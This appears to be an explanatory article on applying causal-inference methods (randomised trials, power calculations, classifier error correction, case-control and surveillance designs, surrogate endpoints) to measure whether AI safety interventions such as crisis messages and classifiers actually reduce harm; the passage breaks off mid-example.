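# Causal methods for measuring the real-world effect of AI safety interventions

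## What it means to measure the effect of a safety intervention

A safety intervention is a change that a developer makes to a deployed AI system, or to the rules for using it, to reduce harm. Its causal effect is the difference between what happens with the intervention and what would have happened without it. Developers can count how often an intervention is triggered and score it on test conversations before release, but they can't tell from either result whether fewer people come to harm. To find out, they need methods from medicine, economics and online platforms, where researchers have long had to separate the effect of a treatment from everything else that happens to the people who receive it.

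### The kinds of intervention

Some interventions change the model itself, as when developers train it to refuse certain requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gives the example of training data in which the model declines to provide bomb-making instructions. Other interventions add systems around the model, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan what the user writes or what the model produces. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that detect restricted biology requests to Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. When a classifier flags something, the system can block the reply or route the request to a safer model. Flagged biology requests to Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological capability. OpenAI announced similar routing for conversations that show acute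 distress, sending them to a slower reasoning model whichever model the user had picked.

Crisis messages point users to help outside the product. On Claude.ai, a suicide and self-harm classifier triggers a banner with helplines and other human support, according to Anthropic's post on user well-being. Account bans remove users from the product. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Age limits exclude a whole group of users. Character.AI, a service for talking with AI personas, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a milder version: ChatGPT predicts whether an account belongs to a minor and applies extra safeguards if so.

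AI agents run commands and edit files on a user's behalf, so their actions need review as well as their words. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to approve actions one by one. Since August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether such a check improves the outcome of a run is a causal question. The question is hard because the answer depends on what the agent would have done next.

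### From a reply to a harm

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with ten million users. Its crisis feature uses a classifier to check each conversation for signs of suicidal intent. When the classifier flags a conversation, the model doesn't give its ordinary reply. It asks whether the user is safe, withholds details about suicide methods and shows a helpline number. The company wants the feature to prevent suicide attempts.

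The feature can prevent an attempt only if it changes the reply, the changed reply leads the user to do something different (call someone, put the means out of reach, wait until morning), and that action affects whether an attempt follows. The company's logs contain the full reply, a little of what the user did next, and almost nothing about the attempt, which happens elsewhere and may appear in a hospital record that the company never sees.

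There is particular reason to doubt the middle of the chain. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh et al., 2025) reviews research showing that helplines reduce immediate risk for people who call them, but that referrals from search engines have done little to get people to call. It also surveys 53 people who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis, just over half of whom had never tried a helpline. The sample is small and was recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, so the exact share is a poor estimate for chatbot users at large. Still, the evidence is enough to show that a helpline can work even when displaying its number does not.

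The response may also vary with risk. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to an AI system for comfort or advice. Most were already in clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to be a burden on other people. Participants with more severe conditions had a weaker preference for crisis escalation. A survey of preferences cannot establish what people do in the moment. But if behaviour follows the same pattern, the crisis feature would be least helpful to the users at greatest risk, and it might drive some users out of a conversation that was helping them.

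An early link in the causal chain can be easier to measure than the final outcome. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) notes that health projects sometimes measure engagement with a message because its effect on health is harder to track. For the crisis feature, the equivalent would be measuring clicks on the helpline number. Clicks are evidence of what users did, but showing an effect on suicide attempts would require separate evidence.

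### Potential outcomes and randomisation

Statisticians make the phrase "what would have happened" precise by giving every user two potential outcomes. Let Y(1) equal 1 if a given user attempts suicide within 90 days when the crisis feature is on for that user, and 0 otherwise. Let Y(0) record the same thing with the feature off. The effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the feature prevents an attempt, 0 if it changes nothing and +1 if it causes one. Nobody can observe this difference, since each user lives through only one of the two situations. A study can estimate its average over a population:

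E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average. This average is one possible estimand, meaning the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, which researchers should state before they choose a method. A full statement for the crisis feature would fix which users count, what the outcome is, how long the study follows people, what everyone else's chatbot does in the meantime, and what the comparison is. The last item is easy to overlook. With the feature off, the user still gets the model's ordinary reply, and training may already have made that reply cautious. The estimand is then whatever the feature adds to a cautious model.

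Randomisation makes the average observable. The company draws lots for each user and turns the feature on for half of them, the treatment arm (Z = 1), leaving the control arm (Z = 0) as it was. Because the draw depends on nothing about the user, the two arms contain the same mix of people apart from chance, and the control arm shows what the treatment arm would have experienced without the feature. In symbols,

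E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

Now suppose that the company skips the lottery, gives everyone the feature, and compares the users who met it (D = 1) with those who never did (D = 0). The difference splits into two parts:

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]).

The term before the plus sign is the feature's effect on the users who encountered it. The term in brackets is confounding, the difference in risk that would have existed without the feature. In an invented example, users who trigger the classifier have a 2% risk of an attempt without the feature and a 1.6% risk with it, while everyone else has a 0.1% risk. The feature prevents one in five attempts among the people it reaches, but the raw comparison of 1.6% with 0.1% makes it look as though the feature multiplies the risk by sixteen.

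Confounding can also make an intervention look more effective than it is, which is harder to spot. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared coding sessions flagged by the company's safety pipeline in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic does not report assigning the modes at random. Teams that had switched auto mode on may have differed from other teams in skill or in the systems they let the agent access, and the mode itself may affect which sessions get flagged. The same article reports a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one planted dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. Differences between teams cannot explain this result because the commands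 were the same, but the study measures only detection of planted commands in a test environment, so the size of the reduction in real damage remains unknown.

### Why before and after may mislead

A developer that launches an intervention for everyone at once has no control group, so the obvious substitute is the period before launch. If suicide attempts among a chatbot's users fall by a fifth in the quarter after a crisis feature launches, the developer can attribute that drop to the feature only if nothing else would have changed the number of attempts.

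Several things usually change at once. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced retraining, wider access to crisis hotlines, rerouting of sensitive conversations and reminders to take breaks, so we cannot tell from the 65–80% fall in undesired replies it reported how much the hotlines or reminders contributed. The user base also changes. If a chatbot gains a million office workers or shuts out teenagers, the average risk among its users changes even if no individual is safer. Tracking individuals over time can also mislead, because people trigger the classifier at their worst moments and many would feel better a week later whatever the chatbot had said.

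A changed detector distorts the measurement more subtly, because it alters the count itself. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for its Fable 5 biology classifier, the number of requests that fell back to the weaker model dropped by about 85% in testing, because the new rules changed which requests the classifier flagged. Bans raise the same difficulty. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. An earlier edition of the same page (Anthropic, 2026) lists 1.45 million for the previous half-year. More abuse, more users, better detection or stricter enforcement could each explain this nearly eightfold rise, and the company gives no reason for it.

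A better detector can make the crisis feature look more effective than it is. Suppose the old classifier flags 1,000 users, of whom 20 go on to attempt suicide, a rate of 2%. A more sensitive version flags the same people and 1,000 milder cases, of whom 4 attempt suicide. The rate among flagged users falls to 24 in 2,000, or 1.2%, even though no attempts have been prevented.

### Whose effect, and at what scale

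Most users will never trigger the crisis feature, so analysts distinguish its effect on everyone assigned to the treatment arm, called the intention-to-treat effect, from its effect on the users who encounter it. If 1 user in 200 triggers the classifier during the study, and the feature lowers those users' risk of an attempt from 2% to 1.6%, there are 4 fewer attempts per 1,000 users who trigger it and 2 fewer per 100,000 users assigned. The company can use the intention-to-treat effect to judge what the feature does for its users as a whole, and a clinician can use the other effect to judge whether the reply works.

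To estimate a feature's effect on the users who encounter it, the company has to know which control users would have encountered it. *Zero to Hero* (2021), a paper on online experiments, separates users who would trigger a feature if they had access to it from those who would not. One way to identify the first group in the control arm is to run the classifier there silently. The company can then compare users in both arms from their first flag onwards, because the new reply can affect later flags but not the first. This requires the company to detect signs of suicidal intent and still give the ordinary reply, which it may judge unacceptable. It could instead randomise users between two versions of a crisis reply, but it would then learn which version works better without learning how much either improves on the ordinary reply.

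The people who trigger a classifier also differ from the people at risk. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm shows the banner to users who are writing fiction on the subject, and its detection systems also cover users who seek advice on helping someone else. Some people at risk never trigger a classifier. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) gives an example with two groups of users in a ratio of 1 to 2. If the feature triggers for 10% of the smaller group and 50% of the larger, the ratio among triggered users becomes 1 to 10. If the smaller group were users who hint at their intentions and the larger group were users who state them, a trial among triggered users would provide very little evidence about those who hint.

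The effect on one user can also differ from the effect of full rollout. The notation Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that a user's outcome depends only on that user's own assignment. *Close Enough?* (2022), which analyses 1,673 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook, makes this assumption, arguing that large spillovers between users are unlikely there. The assumption is less safe for the crisis feature. A helpline may be able to answer the few thousand extra callers the feature sends during a trial, but if it sends ten times as many after rollout, they may have to wait, and so may callers who have never used the chatbot. A regulator or board usually wants to know the difference between everyone having the feature and nobody having it.

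The treatment may also change during a study. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run studies, nearly all of them randomised, of how AI affects human performance. The experts described control groups that could easily get AI elsewhere and models that changed partway through a study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version to prevent such changes. If a company updates its chatbot in both arms midway, the comparison is still fair, but the result is an average over two versions of the feature, one of which no longer exists. Control users who open a rival chatbot may also find a similar feature there.

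### Why a test score is not an effect on harm

Most published evidence on safety interventions consists of test results. The Frontier Model Forum's overview of how developers assess their safeguards lists classifier accuracy, resistance to circumvention, adversarial exercises and monitoring after deployment. In Anthropic's tests of how its models handle suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in simulated high-risk conversations involving suicide and self-harm, safe responses from ChatGPT's default model at the time improved by 39%.

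Such scores depend heavily on the choice of test conversations, as the gap between 98.6% and 86% for a single model suggests. Developers often pick hard cases on purpose. Anthropic's auto mode classifier missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, and the company warns against reading that as the miss rate on real traffic. Even a perfectly representative test would measure only the model's reply, so evaluators would still have to assume what the user did next and whether it caused harm. The score also leaves out what the user would have done otherwise. A refusal prevents far less harm when the user can find the same information with a quick search.

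Varadarajan and colleagues reviewed clinically grounded evaluations of general-purpose chatbots and concluded that none has been shown to predict safety or outcomes among high-risk users in the real world. Paskov and colleagues likewise write that benchmarks alone poorly predict downstream impacts. Test scores are still useful for ruling out some effects. If the crisis feature does not improve the model's replies in tests, it is unlikely to prevent attempts through better replies.

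### Four obstacles

A randomised trial of the crisis feature would answer the question in principle, but the harm is so rare that even a large trial would give a noisy estimate. With ten million users split evenly and the invented risks above, the company should expect about 5,475 attempts in the control arm and 5,375 in the treatment arm. Chance alone would typically move this difference of 100 by about 100 in either direction.

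Harm can also appear after an experiment ends. A/B tests, the randomised experiments that online companies run on their users, tend to last days or weeks, while dependence on a chatbot may take months to damage someone's life. Researchers can measure an earlier outcome instead, called a surrogate endpoint, or withhold the intervention from a randomly chosen group, called a holdout, for a long time. Harm also spreads between users, so protecting one person changes the risk to another. A banned user may return under a new account or move to a different product.

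The remaining obstacle is measuring effects when most of the harm would come from rare, extreme events. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries because it judged that misuse of biology could be catastrophic. If the company had randomised the classifiers for a year and no attack had occurred in either arm, the estimated effect on attacks would have been zero, whether the classifiers were useless or had removed most of a small risk of mass death.

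## Detecting an effect on harms that are rare

Even with ten million users, a trial of the crisis feature would probably be too noisy to show whether the feature works. To plan a trial that could give a clear answer, researchers start with its statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By convention, they require 80% power and accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none. Meeting both standards for rare harms requires a very large trial.

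### How many users a trial needs

Let p1 be the risk of harm in the control arm, p2 the risk in the treatment arm, and n the number of users in each. The arms will produce about n × p1 and n × p2 cases. Counts of rare, independent events vary by roughly the square root of their expected size, so the difference between the arms has a mean of n(p1 − p2) and a standard deviation of √(n(p1 + p2)). A test at the 5% level declares an effect when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. For that to happen four times in five, the mean has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations further out, which makes 2.80 in total:

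n(p1 − p2) = 2.80 × √(n(p1 + p2))

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of users per arm:

n = 7.84 × (p1 + p2) / (p1 − p2)²

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the general formula, which uses the variance of the outcome in each arm. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is nearly equal to p when p is small.

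Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 100,000 a year and an intervention cuts it by 20%. Then p1 is 0.00001 and p2 is 0.000008, and the trial needs about 35 million users per arm, each followed for a year. Small effects require especially large samples because, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) points out, the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. In the crisis feature example, attempts are about a hundred times more common than this harm, but the feature lowers the risk across all users by less than 2%, so the trial would need about 42 million users per arm.

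### Why the number of cases matters

Multiplying n by p1 + p2 gives the total number of cases that the trial has to collect. If the intervention prevents a fraction k of the harm, that total is

7.84 × ((2 − k) / k)²

The baseline risk has dropped out of the formula. It determines only how many users the company must enrol to obtain the cases.

| Share of harm prevented | Cases needed in both arms | Users per arm if the harm strikes 1 in 1,000 | Users per arm if it strikes 1 in 100,000 |
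|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,830 | 1.5 million | 149 million |
| 20% | 635 | 353,000 | 35 million |
| 50% | 71 | 47,000 | 4.7 million |

For this reason, studying only flagged users may help less than one would expect. Suppose that everyone who suffers the 1-in-100,000 harm first triggers a classifier, and that the classifier flags 1 user in 200. The harm then affects 1 flagged user in 500, and the formula gives a sample size of only 176,000 flagged users per arm. But finding that many still takes 35 million users per arm, the same traffic as a study of all users. The company does save on follow-up, because it has to trace about 353,000 people through hospital records instead of 70 million.

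Leaving out people whom the classifier never flags reduces the traffic needed when much of the harm happens to them. In the crisis feature example, they account for about nine in ten attempts. Those attempts add noise to both arms and provide no information about the feature's effect, so excluding them reduces the requirement from about 42 million users per arm to 3.5 million. The company would again have to run the classifier silently in the control arm.

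Adjusting for prior behaviour helps much less. Companies that test changes on common outcomes, such as time spent in an app, often correct for what each user did before the experiment. If the earlier behaviour correlates with the outcome at ρ, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − ρ². The method assumes only that the earlier data predate the assignment, so the treatment can't have affected them. With rare harms, though, even most people at high risk are unharmed. If 1% of users suffer half of all cases of the 1-in-100,000 harm, their risk is fifty times the average but still only 1 in 2,000. ρ² is then about 0.0002, and the adjustment would reduce the required sample of 35 million users by fewer than 10,000.

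### When the detector makes mistakes

All of this assumes that the company can tell who was harmed. It usually uses a classifier to detect problems that appear inside the product, and if a problem is rare, the classifier's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. OpenAI compares this to medical screening, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

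OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that a classifier flags 90% of these users (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 real cases and about 1,000 of the other 998,500 users, so only about 57% of its flags would be correct.

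Suppose an intervention cuts the real number of cases by 65%, from 1,500 to 525. The classifier catches about 472 of the remaining cases and still raises about 1,000 false alarms, so the company would see total flags fall by 37%, from 2,349 to 1,472. As a rough rule, the measured fall equals the true fall multiplied by the share of flags that were correct before the intervention. This dilution also reduces statistical power. To detect a 20% fall in real cases from the same baseline, a trial would need about 235,000 users per arm with a perfect detector and about 477,000 with this classifier.

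Missed cases distort the estimated effect less than false alarms do. A classifier that caught only 60% of real cases but never raised a false alarm would still show the full 65% fall, though the estimate would rest on fewer cases.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest handles the problem when it estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. If θ is the true prevalence, r the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, the measured prevalence is rθ + f(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives a standard correction:

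θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.235% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) recovers the true 0.15%. But the answer depends heavily on the false positive rate, f. If the company believed f was 0.05% when it was really 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.21%.

A single correction for both arms also assumes that the classifier makes the same errors in each. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) states the broader requirement that the classifier generalise to every condition being compared. A safety intervention can easily violate this requirement. For example, users who have seen the crisis message once may only hint at their intentions the next time to avoid seeing it again. If that lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 72% in the treatment arm, flags would fall by about 11% even if the number of suicidal users stayed the same.

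### What human labels can repair

Human reviewers can correct a classifier, but a random sample wastes most of their effort, since 10,000 random users would include only about 15 real cases. It is more efficient to sample heavily among users with high classifier scores and lightly among the rest, then weight each labelled user by the inverse of their probability of selection. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) recommends this when real cases are scarce. It also warns against estimating prevalence from a classifier trained on other data without collecting at least some human labels.

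In the million-user example, reviewers might read the conversations of 1,000 of the 2,349 flagged users and 10,000 of the unflagged ones. They would find about 575 real cases among the flagged users they reviewed, which implies 1,350 in the whole flagged group. They should expect to find one or two in the unflagged sample. Each of these represents about 100 cases among all unflagged users, so the overall estimate would be 1,350 if they found none and 1,650 if they found three. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the cases the classifier missed.

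Pinterest uses a continuous version of this scheme. An item's chance of being sampled rises with its views and its risk score, with a small minimum so that any item can be sampled. Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 at the same labelling budget. When they badly degraded the score in a simulation, the confidence interval widened by 63% but the bias stayed below 0.3%. Relying too heavily on the score is riskier. Raising it to the fourth power gave a few items very large weights, which made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

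These corrections treat the reviewers' labels as correct. Pinterest has a language model do most of the labelling and sends a random subsample to people. Even expert labels are uncertain for conversations about mental health. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time. If reviewers wrongly label 1 ordinary conversation in 1,000 as suicidal, these false positives can outnumber the real cases, which is the problem that human review was meant to correct.

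Prediction-powered inference combines human labels on a few users with the classifier's output on everyone. The estimate for one arm has two parts:

average prediction among unlabelled users + average of (human label − prediction) among labelled users

If the classifier flags too many people, the average in the second part is negative and lowers the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the result is unbiased even when the predictions are biased. Without this correction, confidence intervals that treated the predictions as true missed the correct value in each of the real datasets examined in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

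How much labelling this saves depends on the classifier. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the number of labels needed falls by a fraction R², the squared correlation between predictions and true labels. For the classifier above, their formulas give an R² of about 0.52. A study of the 20% fall would need about 119,000 randomly chosen labelled users per arm instead of 235,000, if it also had a much larger pool of unlabelled users. The method does not reduce the number of cases that must occur, because it cannot do better than labelling everyone. It also assumes that the labelled users are a random sample of the group they represent, so reviewers need a separate sample from each arm. If they labelled only the control arm, the method would not correct for any change in the classifier's errors in the treatment arm.

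Labels still cover only what happens in conversations, so to count suicide attempts researchers need information from outside the product.

### Starting from the people who were harmed

When a harm puts people in hospital, researchers can start with the patients and work backwards to find what they were exposed to. Epidemiologists did this with RotaShield, the first vaccine licensed in the United States against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants.

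Trials before licensing had given weak evidence that rotavirus vaccines might cause intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment folds into another. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that across 27 trials of several candidate vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed the condition, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, and regulators licensed RotaShield in August 1998 with intussusception listed as a possible side effect.

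By July 1999, a national voluntary reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in infants given rotavirus vaccine. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* describes the evidence at that point, which was ambiguous. About 1.5 million doses had been given, so 14 to 16 infants would have been expected to develop the condition within a week of a dose by chance alone, and only 11 such cases had been reported from the period when those doses were given. But voluntary reporting misses some cases, and 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of vaccination. Early data from a California health plan put the risk in that week at 5.7 times the usual level, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. CDC acknowledged that this study and a similar one in Minnesota lacked adequate power, but it still recommended suspending the vaccine and started larger investigations.

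A case-control study compares people who suffered a harm with similar people who didn't. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo et al., 2001) compared 429 infants in 19 states who had intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, with 1,763 who didn't. The odds of having received a first dose 3 to 14 days earlier were 21.7 times as high among the sick infants. Because the condition affects 1 child in 2,000 to 3,000 before the age of one, a study that followed healthy infants forward would have needed about a million of them to see as many cases. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine, RotaShield, in October 1999. It was estimated to have caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

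To study the crisis feature in this way, researchers would find people treated for a suicide attempt, choose comparable people who had not attempted suicide, and check whether the feature had been available to each of them. They should not ask who had seen the helpline message, because seeing it is a sign of high risk. If half the population had the feature and it prevented a fifth of attempts, about 44% of the patients would have had it. Researchers would still need several hundred patients to tell 44% from 50%. They would also have to assume that the feature was as common in the comparison group as in the population the patients came from.

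A self-controlled case series uses only people who were harmed. It compares the rate of harm shortly after an exposure with the rate at other times within the same person, which removes the effect of any difference between people that stays constant over time. According to *Current Approaches to Vaccine Safety Using Observational Data*, the design is reportedly as powerful as following a full population, because people who never suffer the harm add very little information about the effect. Murphy and colleagues also ran this analysis and found that the rate was 29.4 times as high 3 to 14 days after a first dose as at other times, close to their case-control result.

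A self-controlled case series works only if repeat events are independent or very rare, the harm does not affect later exposure, and the harm does not cut the observation short. *Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella* lists these conditions, and real data often violate them. In *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing*, hospital admissions dipped in the 28 days before vaccination, probably because people who had just been ill postponed it, and some patients died, which ended their records. The analysts treated those 28 days as a separate period. Whitaker, Weldeselassie and Farrington (2026), in *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies*, found that such an adjustment is unnecessary if the delayed vaccinations still fall within the observation period, but may be needed if they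 fall after it.

The crisis message is a poor fit for this design. It appears when a user's risk is unusually high, so suicide attempts would cluster in the days after it even if it prevented some of them. A death by suicide also ends the observation. The design is better suited to harms that follow within days of a change whose timing is unrelated to the user's state, such as a model update that reaches regions on different dates.

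### Linked records and repeated checks

Researchers cannot learn from voluntary reports how many people were exposed without coming to harm. For vaccines, the United States also has the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccination records to later diagnoses at a group of health plans. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, reports that it covers more than nine million people at any time. A study number links each patient's files. Each health plan keeps the identifying data, runs code from a coordinating centre and sends back only the minimum needed for the analysis.

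A chatbot company could arrange something similar by having a health system match users to hospital records and return only the number of attempts in each arm. If the matching found 60% of attempts in both arms, the estimated percentage reduction would still be right, but the trial of the 1-in-100,000 harm would need 59 million users per arm instead of 35 million. The estimate would be biased if the intervention changed who seeks care. For example, a helpline that persuaded people to go to hospital after an attempt would add attempts to the treatment arm's records, making the intervention look less effective than it was.

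With regular access to such records, researchers can check for harm as the data arrive. But if they run an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. Sequential methods keep the overall chance at 5% by setting a stricter threshold in advance.

The Datalink team began with a test that compares two hypotheses, no effect and a relative risk chosen beforehand. Suppose that researchers expect 100 cases and observe 120. If they chose a relative risk of 1.2, the data favour an effect. If they chose 2.0, the same data favour no effect, because a doubling would have produced about 200 cases. Davis recounts how the team ran into this problem with a new childhood vaccine. Martin Kulldorff, one of its statisticians, then developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, which uses whatever relative risk fits the data best.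 In its simplest form, with O observed cases and E expected ones, the test statistic is

O × ln(O / E) − (O − E)

when O is larger than E, and zero otherwise. Researchers declare a signal as soon as it passes the threshold.

When the team replayed old data week by week, the system easily flagged RotaShield. In a replay for whooping cough vaccines, the newer vaccine at first appeared to cause more seizures than the older one, although earlier trials had suggested the opposite. This was probably because the health plans had become better at recording seizures, and the result reversed once the team controlled for the trend. A company that upgrades its classifier while monitoring an intervention would face the same problem.

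A randomised control arm avoids this problem because both arms pass through the same detector at the same time, but most vaccine surveillance has no such arm. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 18 studies that used this kind of monitoring, and 78% compared new cases with historical rates. They also describe a false alarm in which early monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix suggested a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the excess did not last. Records can also arrive late, so some Datalink studies wait 12 weeks for the data to fill in. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests usually assume that data from earlier checks stay fixed. A company that relabels old conversations under a new policy would violate that assumption.

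Vaccine surveillance is also easier than confirming that a safety feature works. RotaShield multiplied the risk at least twentyfold in a short window after the first dose, an increase that a small number of cases can reveal. Detecting that a safety feature prevents a fifth of a harm takes about 635 cases, and somewhat more if researchers check repeatedly. Companies can therefore use sequential monitoring to detect an intervention that badly backfires long before they can use it to show that one works.

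### A trial designed around a rare complication

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when RotaShield was withdrawn, and it decided to test whether RotaTeq caused intussusception before licensing. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the resulting trial, which enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites. Most new vaccines are tested on 5,000 to 10,000 people. Even with so many infants, the researchers expected only about 8 cases of intussusception among the first 60,000 during the relevant weeks if the vaccine was harmless.

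With so few cases, the trial could not estimate the risk precisely, so its designers settled for ruling out a large one. Each time doctors confirmed a case, an independent board looked up which arm the infant was in. The board could recommend stopping the trial if the vaccine arm had significantly more cases. If the vaccine is harmless and the arms are equal in size, each case is equally likely to fall in either arm. The probability of six cases in a row among vaccinated infants is then 1 in 64, low enough to count as significant under the stopping rule. If the trial ran to the end, the upper limit of the confidence interval for the relative risk had to be 10 or lower. If 60,000 infants were not enough, the plan allowed the trial to add groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000.

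In simulations, this design stopped the trial of a harmless vaccine 6% of the time and the trial of a vaccine like RotaShield at least 85% of the time. The design depended on careful follow-up, because one or two missed cases could have changed the conclusion. Staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and lost track of fewer than 0.1% of the infants.

*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases within 42 days of a dose among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 who received a placebo. The relative risk, adjusted for the sequential design, was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. The trial had met its criterion, but the data were compatible with the vaccine cutting the risk by more than half or multiplying it by six.

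After licensing, studies in several countries found 1 to 2 extra cases per 100,000 infants for RotaTeq and for its competitor Rotarix, about a tenth of RotaShield's effect, according to *Childhood Intussusception*. In the United States, *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) estimated about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses of RotaTeq, or about eight among the 507,874 first doses in the health plan records it used. The same risk would have caused half a case among the 34,035 vaccinated infants in the trial. A randomised trial would have needed about 2.5 million infants per arm to detect it reliably, given the background rate that the trial's designers assumed and a three-week risk period.

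## Surrogate endpoints and when they can stand in for harm

When a harm is too rare for researchers to collect enough cases, they often measure a surrogate endpoint instead. Medicine has relied on surrogates for decades, and a heart trial in the late 1980s showed that they can be badly misleading.

Many heart attack survivors later died suddenly, and the risk was higher for those with frequent premature ventricular beats, which are extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, they had no verified evidence that the drugs reduced sudden death.

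The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice in patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose premature beats the drugs suppressed, so treatment had improved the surrogate in everyone who entered the comparison. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

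*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the two drugs, reports a 3.6-fold increase in deaths from arrhythmia. It also criticises doctors for extending the result to patients with heart conditions that CAST did not study. In general, a surrogate's success or failure is evidence only about one kind of treatment in one population.

### What a valid surrogate requires

In the year that CAST's first results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, required that a test for an effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. In practice, researchers use a condition about risk. Let Z be the arm, S the surrogate and Y the harm. The condition is

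P(Y = 1 | S, Z = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S, Z = 0)

In other words, once researchers know a person's surrogate outcome, learning which arm the person was in does not improve their estimate of that person's risk of harm. Suppose the surrogate for the crisis feature is whether the model gave a good reply. Users who got a good reply must then face the same risk whether the feature was on or off, and the same must be true of users who got a bad reply.

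CAST violated this condition. The drugs reduced premature beats, and patients with fewer premature beats had a lower risk of death. If the count of premature beats had captured the drugs' whole effect on survival, the treated patients would have died less often. Instead they died more often, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way the count did not capture.

A strong correlation between surrogate and harm does not rule this out, because a third factor can cause both. A badly damaged heart can cause premature beats and sudden death, and removing the beats does not repair the heart. Similarly, users in the worst distress may write messages that are harder to answer well, and they are also more likely to come to harm. Bad replies would then predict harm even if they had no effect on it.

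### The surrogate paradox

Suppose a company has 100,000 at-risk conversations, and harm follows 0.1% of those with a good reply and 0.3% of those with a bad one. If 80% of replies are good, the company should expect 80 harms after good replies and 60 after bad ones, or 140 in total. A new version of the crisis feature raises the share of good replies to 90%. If nothing else changes, the company should expect 90 harms after good replies and 30 after bad ones, or 120 in total.

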